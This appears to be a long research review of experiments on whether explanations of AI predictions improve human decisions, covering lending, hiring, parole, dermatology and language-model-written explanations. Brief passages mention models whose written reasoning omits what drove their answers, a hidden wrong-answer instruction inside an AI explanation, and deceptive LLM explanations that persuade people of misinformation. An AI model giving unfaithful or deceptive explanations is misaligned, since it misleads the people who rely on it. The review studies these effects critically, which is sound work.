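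When people could see gender on the screen, explanations made them more likely to call the model unfair. When university served as a proxy for gender, explanations had no significant effect on this judgement. In both cases, people who saw explanations accepted fewer women than people who saw only the predictions. So even people who could see that the model used gender tended to follow its predictions. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the explanations may have helped people rationalise the unfair predictions. They also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which people who had seen explanations made less fair decisions even after they lost access to the model.

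Explanations also made people's decisions more accurate in this experiment, but this was partly due to its design. The researchers had assigned genders to the loan records so that women paid late more often, which meant following the bias counted as being right.

Halfway through, the researchers told everyone that the model failed the four-fifths rule. They also showed some people a chart of how strongly each university was associated with women. Together, the two disclosures made people who saw universities but no explanations more aware of the unfairness, but did not significantly change their decisions. When people also had explanations, such disclosures improved both their awareness and the balance of their decisions. This makes sense, because people can use a bar for "women's college" to tell which predictions to correct once they know that the college is a proxy for gender. However,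 some participants may have done what the researchers seemed to want, since the disclosure said that decision-makers should follow the rule.

Schoeffer and colleagues varied the explanation while keeping the model's recommendations the same. They trained two models to guess from a short biography whether someone was a professor or a teacher. One used words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The other used words associated with gender, including pronouns and "husband", but also "dance" and "engineering". They then chose 14 biographies on which the two models agreed. Both models were wrong about six of them, in line with stereotypes, mistaking three women professors for teachers and three men teachers for professors.

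The 600 participants saw the same recommendations, with job-related words, gender-related words or nothing highlighted. People who saw gender-related words highlighted rated the model's fairness at 2.54 out of 5, compared with 3.53 for job-related words. They also overruled the model more often, by 4.5 percentage points according to Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas summary of the study. But they overruled correct recommendations as well as incorrect ones, and their accuracy was 58.0%, which was not statistically significantly different from the 56.9% for job-related words or the 59.5% without highlighting.

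Without explanations, people mistook 41.3% of the women professors for teachers but only 21.9% of the men. Gendered highlights cut this gap from about 19 percentage points to 9.7, because people made fewer such mistakes about women and more about men. Their decisions became fairer by a measure that compares error rates, but they were no better at recognising who was a professor.

Job-related highlights instead widened the gap. This result is more worrying because those explanations were faithful and mentioned nothing improper. The recommendations still followed stereotypes, and people accepted more of the stereotyped mistakes about men than they did with no explanation. A checker who treats a list of job-related words as evidence of fair outcomes can therefore make things worse.

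Jabbour and colleagues tested whether experts, who know which details are irrelevant, do better with accidental cues. In their randomised study, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023, clinicians diagnosed hospital patients from written case descriptions. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), Patient Safety Learning's summary of the study, reports that clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they had a standard model's predictions and explanations. A deliberately biased model reduced accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not undo the harm.

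Some of those explanations showed the fault directly. They highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Clinicians presumably know that bone density is irrelevant to the diagnosis, but they may not realise that a highlighted patch of an X-ray indicates bone density, because a heatmap shows only a location and the viewer has to work out which feature there affected the model's output.

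### Group figures and repeated tests

If unequal outcomes are visible only across many cases, one remedy is to show people the group figures while they decide. Daish and colleagues tried this by asking 48 people in the US to grant or deny parole. They chose cases from a well-known set of criminal records and balanced them so that race and sex had no connection with reoffending. Each person decided some cases alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with a recommendation plus a chart showing how biased the AI was against an ethnic group and which inputs contributed to the bias. The recommendations and charts were simulated, and the recommendations were right half the time.

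Daish and colleagues conclude that people made significantly fairer decisions with the charts than alone. One of their measures is the absolute difference between a person's accuracy on black candidates and on white candidates. But people decided 8 cases alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts, and chance produces larger differences when there are fewer cases. The last column shows the average difference expected from unbiased people who are right 60% of the time, which is roughly how accurate these participants were.

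| Condition | Cases per person | Average difference found | Expected from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 26.6 points | 27 points |
| AI recommendation | 16 | 16.7 points | 19 points |
| Recommendation and bias chart | 32 | 11.1 points | 14 points |

Daish and colleagues report that, in a simulation they ran beforehand, the unequal numbers of cases had no significant effect. But those unequal numbers alone would produce about the same improvement on this measure, so the experiment is weak evidence that the charts reduced bias. The charts also lowered the tool's usability score from 72.8 to 65.2 out of 100. They are still worth testing with equal numbers of cases, given how the disclosures worked in Goyal and colleagues' experiment.

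An auditor can also look for bias without relying on explanations. This is useful with language models because, as Turpin and colleagues found, their written reasoning may leave out what influenced their answers. The auditor can submit the same job application many times under different names and compare the answers. Bertrand and Mullainathan used this method on human employers and found that résumés with white-sounding names were more likely to get a call back than identical ones with African-American-sounding names.

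Such a test needs a lot of applications. Suppose a model recommends an interview for 50% of applications with one kind of name and 45% with another. An auditor would need about 1,600 separate applications of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual statistical threshold. A company can easily run that many through its own model, but a rejected applicant has only a single answer and its explanation. The auditor also has to choose what to vary. If she changes only the names, she won't find out whether the model marks down applicants who mention a particular college or neighbourhood.

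## Do explanations improve decisions? Measures, experiments and pooled results

A loan officer has to decide on each application as it comes in, usually with an AI system's recommendation in front of her, whereas an auditor can run the system thousands of times before reaching a verdict. Developers add explanations hoping the loan officer will follow the good recommendations and reject the bad ones. Many experiments have tested whether people do this, and the results can look very good or very poor depending on what the experiments compare.

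### What to compare with what

The loan officer from the section on learning judged 60 of 100 files correctly alone and 80 with the system's advice. If she gets 82 right when the advice comes with explanations, comparing 82 with 60 would attribute a 22-point gain to "explainable AI", although 20 of those points come from the advice. Researchers need another group of people who see the same recommendations without explanations to measure what the explanations add.

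The system's accuracy on its own also matters. If it is right on 80 of the files, the bank could let it decide alone and do as well as the officer does with its advice. Researchers use the term *complementary performance* when a person and an AI together do better than either would alone.

Studies score people on different scales, so anyone who wants to combine them has to convert the results to a common unit:

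standardised mean difference = (average score with explanations − average score without) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far individual scores typically lie from the average. If it is 10 points among loan officers, a rise from 80 to 82 is a standardised difference of 0.2. By convention, 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. The analyses below mostly use Hedges' g, a version that corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences.

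An average score can also hide how people reached it. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. People underrely on the AI when they override its right answers and overrely on it when they follow its wrong ones. The table splits the officer's 100 files accordingly. Each file needs a yes or a no, so overriding a wrong answer always gives the right one.

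| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers she followed | 70 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong answers she overrode | 10 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 80 of 100 | 82 of 100 |

Her accuracy has risen by two points, but she now catches 30% of the system's mistakes, down from 50%. She agrees with the system on 90 files instead of 80. If the bank employs her mainly to catch mistakes, the explanations have made her worse at this.

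If she kept following right answers and overriding wrong ones at the same rates, the explanations would raise her accuracy only with a system that was right more than about 73% of the time. With a system that was right on only 60 of 100 files, they would lower her accuracy from 72.5% to 69%. With the original system, she rejects six fewer right answers and accepts four more wrong ones when she sees explanations, so the bank loses overall if accepting a wrong answer costs more than one and a half times as much as rejecting a right one.

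These counts don't show whether the advice changed her mind, since she might have given the same answers without it. In many experiments, people therefore answer once before they see the advice and again afterwards. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used multi-step decisions like this. They also found that researchers don't agree on how to measure it, so "appropriate reliance" can mean different things in different studies.

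### When people and the AI are about equally good

Several early studies found that people made better decisions with explanations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in nearly all of these studies the AI alone would have done better than the person and the AI together. In one study of fake hotel reviews, for example, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI alone 87.0%, and the two together 74.6%. When the AI is so much more accurate than its users, an explanation can raise their accuracy just by making them agree with the AI more often.

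Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers, who judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law school questions. Workers earned a bonus for scoring above 90% on the reviews, which they couldn't do just by copying the AI. They found out after each answer whether it was correct.

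Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and how confident it was, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was a set of highlighted words supporting either the recommended answer alone or both answers. An "adaptive" version showed support for both answers only when the AI was unsure. For the law school questions, the explanations were short written arguments adapted from a test-preparation book.

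On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. With the AI's recommendation and confidence they reached 89%, which beat both people and the AI alone. Adding highlights for the recommended answer gave 88%. On the other two tasks, people with the AI's help also beat both people and the AI alone, but no explanation significantly improved on showing the AI's confidence. Highlights chosen by a person did no better.

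Explanations changed people's behaviour even though these averages were nearly equal. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining only the recommended answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, much as in the 100-file example. On the book reviews, however, the same kind of explanation raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes there, so they learned to rely on it less.

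This comparison is a demanding test of explanations, because a confidence score already shows people when the AI is unsure. Explanations might help more in a system without one. But a confidence score is easy to display, and this experiment gives developers who can provide a reliable one little reason to expect further benefit from highlighted words.

### Making people think

One possible reason for these results is that people don't think hard about explanations. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried to make people think harder about them. In their experiment, 199 online workers looked at pictures of meals and chose a similar-tasting substitute for the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, and explained its suggestions by giving how much carbohydrate each substitute would save and how similar it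 would taste.

Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to choose for themselves, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the suggestion. The researchers call these steps *cognitive forcing functions*, a term from medicine for devices, such as checklists, that interrupt a quick judgement. The table shows how often people found the right ingredient to replace.

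| | No AI | AI with explanation | The same, with forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw everything at once followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people using designs that made them think. Making people think more than tripled the share of the AI's mistakes they corrected, though they still did far worse on those questions than people without any AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, so they must also have done worse on questions the AI got right. The averages imply that accuracy on those questions fell from about 72% to 67%.

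No group saw the AI's suggestions without explanations, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the explanations themselves caused any overreliance. But the more people trusted and liked a design, the worse they did when the AI was wrong. Like the 2020 experiment, in which preferences failed to predict decisions, this result gives designers a reason to distrust user ratings.

People who enjoy demanding thought also seemed to benefit more from forced thinking. When the AI was wrong, forced thinking raised the share of the time they got the whole replacement right from 2% to 11%. For everyone else, the share rose from 3% to 6%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Both groups improved about equally on the easier half of the task, finding the ingredient to replace.

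### Making answers cheap to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain, and doubt that overreliance is just a weakness of human thinking. Suppose each mistake the loan officer lets through costs her $50 of her bonus, and the system is wrong on one file in five. A check that always catches the mistake is then worth an average of $10 per file to her. If checking a file takes effort she values at $15, she will follow the system without looking, but she will check if an explanation cuts that effort to $5.

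This could account for many of the disappointing results. Some explanations don't make an AI's answer any easier to check. In a reading test, following an explanation can take as long as reading the passage, and checking an AI's estimate of the calories in each ingredient is about as hard as estimating them oneself.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with a simulated AI's help. In easy mazes, people followed wrong suggestions about as often with explanations as without them. In harder mazes, explanations reduced overreliance, and reduced it more when they were easier to check. People also relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them more money. In the last study, people put a higher price on explanations that were easy to understand and on explanations for harder mazes.

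These are the clearest cases of explanations reducing overreliance without forcing. But mazes are unusual because anyone who traces a route to the exit knows that it works.

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that an explanation is useful for a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification with any kind of explanation. For example, if a bank's system shows a loan officer that debt took 3 points off an applicant's score, she can check the subtraction, but nothing in the file can confirm that the applicant would default. By contrast, if a lawyer's system cites clause 14 as the reason a contract forbids subletting, she can check the answer by reading the clause.

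Fok and Weld also distinguish two standards for appropriate reliance. Under the *outcome-graded* standard, the officer is wrong to follow the system whenever its answer is wrong. Under the *strategy-graded* standard, she is right to follow it if doing so is a good policy given what she could know. If the system is right on 95% of files like this one and she is right on 60%, she should follow it, and a wrong answer doesn't make that decision a mistake. Most experiments count following a wrong answer as overreliance, which is reasonable when a careful person could have spotted the error but harsh when nobody could have.

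### What the pooled results say

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) gives the most detailed pooled estimate of what explanations add. It covers 33 studies from 27 articles, all measuring how often people chose correctly in classification tasks. It excludes studies in which people had to predict the model's output and studies that gave explanations only after the task.

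People who had an AI with explanations did better than people who had no help by 0.52 standard deviations, with a 95% interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.28 to 0.76. This difference combines the value of the advice with that of the explanation. Compared with people who had the AI's advice alone, they did better by only 0.09 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.16, based on 7,706 participants. In Bansal and colleagues' beer reviews, where individual scores had a standard deviation of five or six points, 0.09 standard deviations would be about half a percentage point.

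Even this estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning features of its design or reporting that could distort the result, such as not saying how people were assigned to groups or dropping some of them afterwards. The table shows the effect of adding explanations to an AI's advice, first by risk of bias and then by type of explanation.

| Studies included | Effect | 95% interval |
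|---|---|---|
| All | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| Feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The weakest studies report the largest benefits. The studies at low risk of bias show no significant effect, and leaving out only the four studies at high risk lowers the pooled estimate to 0.07, which is no longer significant. (Haag calls the 0.11 for studies with some concerns significant, although its interval includes zero.)

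Feature attributions are the only type with a significant effect of its own, but this doesn't show that they work better than the others. The three intervals overlap heavily, and the differences between the types are not significant. Haag's conclusion that the type of explanation does not systematically affect performance goes a little too far, since the intervals for examples and counterfactuals are wide enough to include a useful benefit or real harm.

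The small average also covers studies with quite different results. Five unusual results accounted for most of the disagreement, and without them the estimate was 0.10. The comparison groups also differed, since some saw the AI's confidence and others saw only its answer. Because Haag pooled accuracy, the estimate can't show whether people got better at catching mistakes or simply agreed with the AI more.

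In an earlier analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) similarly found that AI with explanations improved people's performance, but they found no effect of the explanations beyond that of the AI's predictions. Their analysis included only nine articles, so they could easily have missed an effect as small as 0.09.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) used over 100 experiments to compare people working with an AI against whichever of the two was better alone. On average the pair did worse, by 0.23. Working together produced gains when people were better than the AI and losses when the AI was better. About half of the results came from experiments with explanations, and these did not show significantly better decisions than the rest.

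Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, the same three researchers published an update on generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). AI agents searched the literature for the update and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. The table shows the same broad pattern as before.

| Analysis | AI's help against no help | Explanations against AI advice alone | Person and AI against the better of the two |
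|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues (2022) | Positive | No effect found | |
| Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) | 0.64 | | −0.23 |
| Haag (2026) | 0.52 | 0.09 | |
| Vaccaro and colleagues (2026) | 0.53 | | −0.35 |

In the update, people gained more over working alone in experiments where the AI gave explanations than in experiments where it didn't. The baseline is again people without AI help, and the experiments with explanations may also have used better models or more suitable tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues describe such results as exploratory and say that they don't establish causes.

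### How much could an explanation have helped?

An explanation can have a small effect because people used it badly or because it had little to add. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose distinguishing these cases by calculating how well an ideal decision-maker would do.

They begin with a proof that looks discouraging. Software computes an explanation from the case and the AI's prediction, so an ideal decision-maker who already has both learns nothing new from it. Explanations can therefore help only because real people don't extract everything that a case contains. This suggests three quantities to measure:

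value of the cases = best score using the case details − best score knowing only the overall rates

room for improvement = best score using the case details − best score using only people's existing decisions

actual effect = people's score with explanations − people's score without

Suppose 55 of the loan officer's 100 applicants would repay, so approving everyone scores 55. An ideal reader of the files could score 85, and the officer scores 80 with the system's advice. Using the files can therefore raise the score by up to 30 points, and she already gains 25 of those without an explanation. An explanation can add at most 5 more, and hers added 2. A researcher who knew this limit beforehand might pick a different task for the experiment, or the bank might decide that explanations weren't worth building.

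Guo and colleagues applied the method to Bansal and colleagues' data on beer and book reviews. The explanations in that study changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. They contained almost no useful information that people's decisions didn't already reflect, so the analysis would have predicted the disappointing result. The "best score" is an estimate, because calculating it requires sorting complicated texts into rough groups.

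The second set of data came from an experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, where people had much more room to improve. Compared with the AI's prediction alone, highlighted words raised accuracy by 10 points and examples of similar reviews raised it by 8. Highlighting random words raised it by 7. The intervals for real and random highlights overlap, so most of the benefit may have nothing to do with which words are highlighted. People are barely better than chance at this task and the AI is far better, so anything that makes them trust it more will raise their accuracy.

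Guo and colleagues reject Fok and Weld's claim that an explanation is useful only if it lets people verify the answer. For instance, a notice that the system is unreliable doesn't help a doctor verify a particular recommendation, but it may lead her to give more weight to what she can see for herself. Their objection to "only" is fair, since the maze studies show that easy checking helps but don't rule out that explanations can help in other ways.

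### Explanations that shift trust and confidence

Explanations can also change what people think of the AI or of themselves. One recent paper links such changes to worse decisions, and another links them to better ones.

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, asked 200 people whether used cars were worth more or less than $15,000. Each person judged a car, saw an AI's answer, and then judged the car again. About half of them also saw SHAP values. The researchers had tampered with the AI's inputs so that it was right only half the time, no better than guessing. They counted how often people switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, and how often they switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one.

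People who saw explanations found the AI more transparent. The researchers then used a statistical model to relate this feeling to the number of right answers people gave up. They found influences in opposite directions:

| Path from feeling that the AI is transparent | Association with right answers given up |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through more trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through holding the AI responsible for the result | +0.217 |
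| Total | +0.173 |

People who found the AI more transparent were somewhat more likely to give up a right answer because of it, apparently because they trusted it more and felt less responsible. The experiment randomly assigned explanations, but not trust or feelings of transparency, so these links are partly correlational. The effect of the explanations themselves is much less clear, because their correlation with the number of right answers given up was 0.105, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with 200 people. Matschak and colleagues give a plausible account of how explanations could do harm, but their experiment doesn't show that the explanations did any.

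The more hopeful results come from *Knowing (Not) to Know*, which studied delegation. In its first experiment, 149 German estate agents chose, for each of four apartments, whether to price it themselves or let an AI price it without seeing the AI's figure. Before deciding, half of them saw charts of how the AI generally used features such as living space.

A price counted as correct if it was within 10% of the real listing price. Agents without explanations overestimated their own success rate by 43.3 percentage points, and those with explanations by 29.3. The agents with explanations didn't price significantly better, but they were less sure of themselves. They handed over 54% of the apartments, compared with 41% for agents without explanations, and the average error across all apartments fell from €335,426 to €183,929.

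Handing every apartment over to the AI would have reduced the average error further, to €113,524. The result is less impressive than it looks because the AI was so much better than the agents that almost anything that lowered their confidence would have improved the outcome.

A second experiment gives better evidence that explanations helped people choose *which* cases to hand over to the AI. Two hundred finance and insurance workers each judged 30 loans, predicting whether the borrower would repay. With explanations, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 66%. The workers' confidence in their own judgement fell by 6.5 points on loans that people tend to get wrong, but by only 3.6 points on those they tend to get right. The effects on confidence and delegation appeared mainly when the explanations showed that the AI reasoned differently from the person.

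People in both experiments had to delegate before they could see the system's answer, so they were not required to verify it. A loan officer who learns that the system gives great weight to whether an applicant is a new client may realise that she has been ignoring this, and delegate those cases to the system. This helps only if the system is right about new clients; otherwise, the explanation will make her doubt a sound judgement.

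### What quick tasks with online workers leave out

Most of this evidence comes from people paid a few dollars to classify a series of short cases online. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed tested novices. The tested designs, which included explanations, improved appropriate reliance in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six.

Such participants may not even read the explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked online participants to predict which university students would drop out. In one case, they hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer inside the AI's explanation, and 87% of those shown the explanation missed the instruction. Across all cases and designs, 283 people spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice 44.8% of the time.

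Yet these people were not simply careless. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% before they saw the AI's advice to 72.3% afterwards, and those who decided quickly did as well as those who took longer. The hidden instruction was also in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer and they had little reason to read on. Spillner and colleagues found that people spent about half as long on the advice when it matched their own choice. An officer with a pile of applications might also skim, so the problem isn't limited to online studies. But when an experiment finds no benefit, we often can't tell whether the explanation was useless or people didn't read it.

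The tasks are also narrow. Accuracy scores leave out the time people save, and most experiments don't let participants look for more information. A loan officer who reads that a co-signed loan lowered an applicant's score can phone the applicant, find out that the loan has been paid off and correct the record. In an experiment with fixed cases and two buttons, she could only agree or disagree.

Online workers also usually lack the background knowledge that would make an explanation informative. Vaccaro and colleagues (2026) found that these workers gain less from AI than other participants do, though the result is about AI help in general. Clinicians have the background knowledge in their own field, so trials with them are a separate and harder test.

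## Written explanations by language models, and explanations in medicine

Background knowledge affects whether people can check an explanation or only believe it. If an explanation says that a mole has an irregular border, a dermatologist can look at the border and disagree. A patient may look at the mole and begin to see an irregular border, because she doesn't know how much irregularity is normal. This difference matters more now that language models can turn any prediction into a paragraph that both doctors and patients can read easily.

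### How a paragraph differs from a chart

The bank could show the refused applicant a chart of what each input added to her score, and she would have to interpret the numbers herself. A language model could instead write, "Your existing debts are high for your income, so another monthly payment could strain your budget, and we can't offer you a loan." She will read this as an argument, because "so" suggests that the facts before it led to the refusal, although the formula contains nothing about her budget.

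The formula and the attribution method determine the numbers in the chart, but a language model can write a justification for either decision from the same file. If asked to justify an approval, it could write that the applicant earns more than average and has paid off her credit card. For a mole with an uneven border and a uniform colour, it could justify "melanoma" by citing the border or "harmless" by citing the colour.

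A written explanation may also have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer. Charts can have this problem too, but a language model that explains another system's prediction may have only the case and the prediction to work from. It can then suggest reasons why somebody might agree with the prediction, which is justification at best.

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested how AI explanations affected 3,855 diagnostic decisions by 257 medical students. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. Khanna and colleagues attribute this pattern to AI systems producing equally persuasive explanations for good and bad recommendations. Because the AI was right in 73% of cases, the students still gained about 3 points overall.

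### Laypeople judging moles

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared written explanations with other kinds of support in two experiments, one with 623 laypeople and one with 153 primary care physicians. Their paper, *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Their 2025 preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, describes the methods and results at length.

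All participants saw an image classifier's prediction and its confidence. One group saw nothing else. A second also saw a heatmap of the areas that contributed to the prediction, and a third saw similar pictures with the same diagnosis. For the fourth group, GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, wrote an explanation of the classifier's prediction.

The laypeople looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. Half showed melanomas, and the classifier was right about 10 of the 12. People judged each picture once with the AI's help and once without it, and their accuracy was 75.8% with help and 69.7% without. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for each kind of support.

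| Support | AI right | AI wrong | All pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar pictures | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The kinds of support that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. We would expect this if they made people more willing to follow the AI without helping them spot its mistakes. The differences in the last column are not statistically significant, but wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly more with written explanations than with the prediction alone.

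Written explanations did better overall than the prediction alone because the classifier was right 83% of the time. If people responded the same way to a classifier that was right less than about 58% of the time, written explanations would do worse than the prediction alone. Average accuracy also treats mistaking a harmless mole for a melanoma as being as bad as missing a melanoma. AI advice improved accuracy on harmless moles by 11.1 points, which implies a gain of only about one point on melanomas, where a mistake could be fatal.

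Better explanations may not be enough to solve this, because the laypeople often couldn't tell which ones were good. Three dermatologists rated every explanation for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right but the dermatologists gave the explanations low ratings, people still did 11.7 points better with written explanations than with heatmaps.

The written explanations rarely invented features. More often they cited a real medical criterion that the picture met only partly or unclearly. In one case the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that one half of the mole did not match the other. Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, so a layperson who looked it up would have found support for the wrong answer. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have made it sound more confident, so another prompt might do less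 harm.

### Physicians and medical students

The physicians had a much harder task. They entered up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 pictures, using a list of 445 skin diseases. The AI diagnosed roughly 79% of the pictures correctly. Without its help, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct 11.5% of the time, and with it their accuracy rose by 21.5 percentage points.

Accounts of the study differ on how explanations affected clinicians. Zewe's MIT article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, says that clinicians performed best when they saw only the prediction. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that physicians gained 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with a written explanation, but that the difference was not statistically significant. The preprint's 95% interval,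 adjusted for differences between the physicians, runs from about 21 points worse with written explanations to 4 points better. So the experiment doesn't show that the prediction alone is best for physicians, though it gives little reason to expect much benefit from adding text.

In the published abstract, Xu and colleagues write that experienced physicians benefited irrespective of the AI's accuracy. The figures in the preprint support a narrower claim, that wrong advice did these physicians no measurable harm. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy changed by between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no change.

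Even this is weaker evidence about expertise than it seems, because the physicians had far fewer correct answers to lose. They were right 11.5% of the time, compared with about 70% for laypeople. If they were equally accurate on the pictures with wrong suggestions, following every one of those suggestions would have lowered their accuracy by only about 11 points.

Xu and colleagues tried to separate expertise from difficulty by giving the same task to 320 medical students. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. They were also more likely to be "deferential", meaning they got no picture right when the AI was wrong.

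But people can get that label without deferring. A physician who ignores the AI and is right 11.5% of the time has a 78% chance of getting two pictures both wrong, and a 69% chance of getting three all wrong. Students who knew fewer of the diseases would get the label more often for the same reason. It is also unsurprising, then, that people labelled deferential were less accurate before they saw any advice. The label is better evidence of deference among laypeople, because someone who is right 70% of the time has only a 9% chance of getting two pictures wrong on her own.

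Written explanations did help physicians in one clear way, by making their confidence a better guide to their accuracy. Without the AI, their confidence was almost unrelated to whether they were right (a correlation of 0.08), but with written explanations the correlation was 0.49. A doctor who knows when she is unsure can ask a dermatologist, so this could help patients even if her first guess is no better. Among laypeople, written explanations made confidence a poorer guide to accuracy when the AI was wrong.

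### Seeing the advice first

Half the participants in each experiment gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. The others saw the AI's answer immediately, then reconsidered with it hidden. After both rounds, the order made no significant difference to the accuracy of either laypeople or physicians.

Seeing the AI first seemed to make more people deferential. Among laypeople, the deferential share rose by an average of 8.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Among physicians, the largest rise was 19 points, with written explanations. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, quotes him as saying that written explanations shown first produced "particularly strong deference" even in physicians. But the 153 physicians were split into eight groups of about 19, so a 19-point rise is a difference of three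 or four people.

In the preprint's abstract, Xu and colleagues wrote that seeing the AI first led to worse outcomes for both groups when the AI was wrong. In the published abstract, they wrote only that this order may lead to stronger anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. This more cautious claim fits the data better. There is still a good case for asking doctors to answer first, because designs that made people think before following the AI reduced overreliance in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment with meals.

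### A classifier that works on dark and light skin

Xu and colleagues also wanted the classifier to work equally well on different skin tones. For the mole task, they trained a second network to predict skin tone from the classifier's activations, and trained the classifier to make that prediction harder. The classifier's accuracy then differed by 2.1 points between light and dark skin.

Laypeople's accuracy differed by 3.3 points between light and dark skin without the AI, and by 1.7 points with it. Among physicians, who used a different classifier, the gap fell from 4.6 points to 2.9. The laypeople's gap was statistically significant without the AI but not with it, which doesn't establish that the reduction itself was significant.

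No group used a classifier trained without the fairness constraint, so the experiments can't show how much the constraint contributed. General accuracy may matter as much as the constraint. Xu and colleagues discuss earlier work by Groh and colleagues, in which an AI with 84% accuracy narrowed physicians' gap between skin tones, while one with 47% accuracy widened it. In both cases the predictions affected the gap, and doctors didn't need an explanation to benefit.

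### Making the text more persuasive

If written explanations work by persuading people, more persuasive ones might do more harm. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 online participants, who predicted either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone's income was above a certain level. They saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, either alone or with an explanation it had written in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The text appeared word by word, as it does in a chatbot, and participants found out after each decision whether they were right.

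Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, although Marusich and colleagues had expected it to fall as the text became more persuasive. People followed the AI more often when they had explanations, but the increase over the prediction alone was significant only for the neutral style. The extreme style, which used exaggerated and manipulative language, seems to have been too forceful, and people took much longer to decide after reading it.

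Following the AI more often did not raise accuracy, even though the AI was right on most cases. An exploratory analysis suggests this was because much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling which predictions to follow.

In this experiment the model argued for its own prediction, but a dishonest company or a propagandist could ask a model to argue for something false. Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment by Danry and colleagues (2025) in which deceptive explanations by language models changed what people believed about misinformation more often than honest explanations did. This may be because deceivers are not limited to true reasons and can invent the ones most likely to convince.

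### When readers can check the argument

Written explanations can also help people find an AI's mistakes if they have what they need to check the explanations. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with university students, two on visual puzzles and one on law school admission questions. In the puzzles, the solver has to choose the missing piece in a pattern of shapes.

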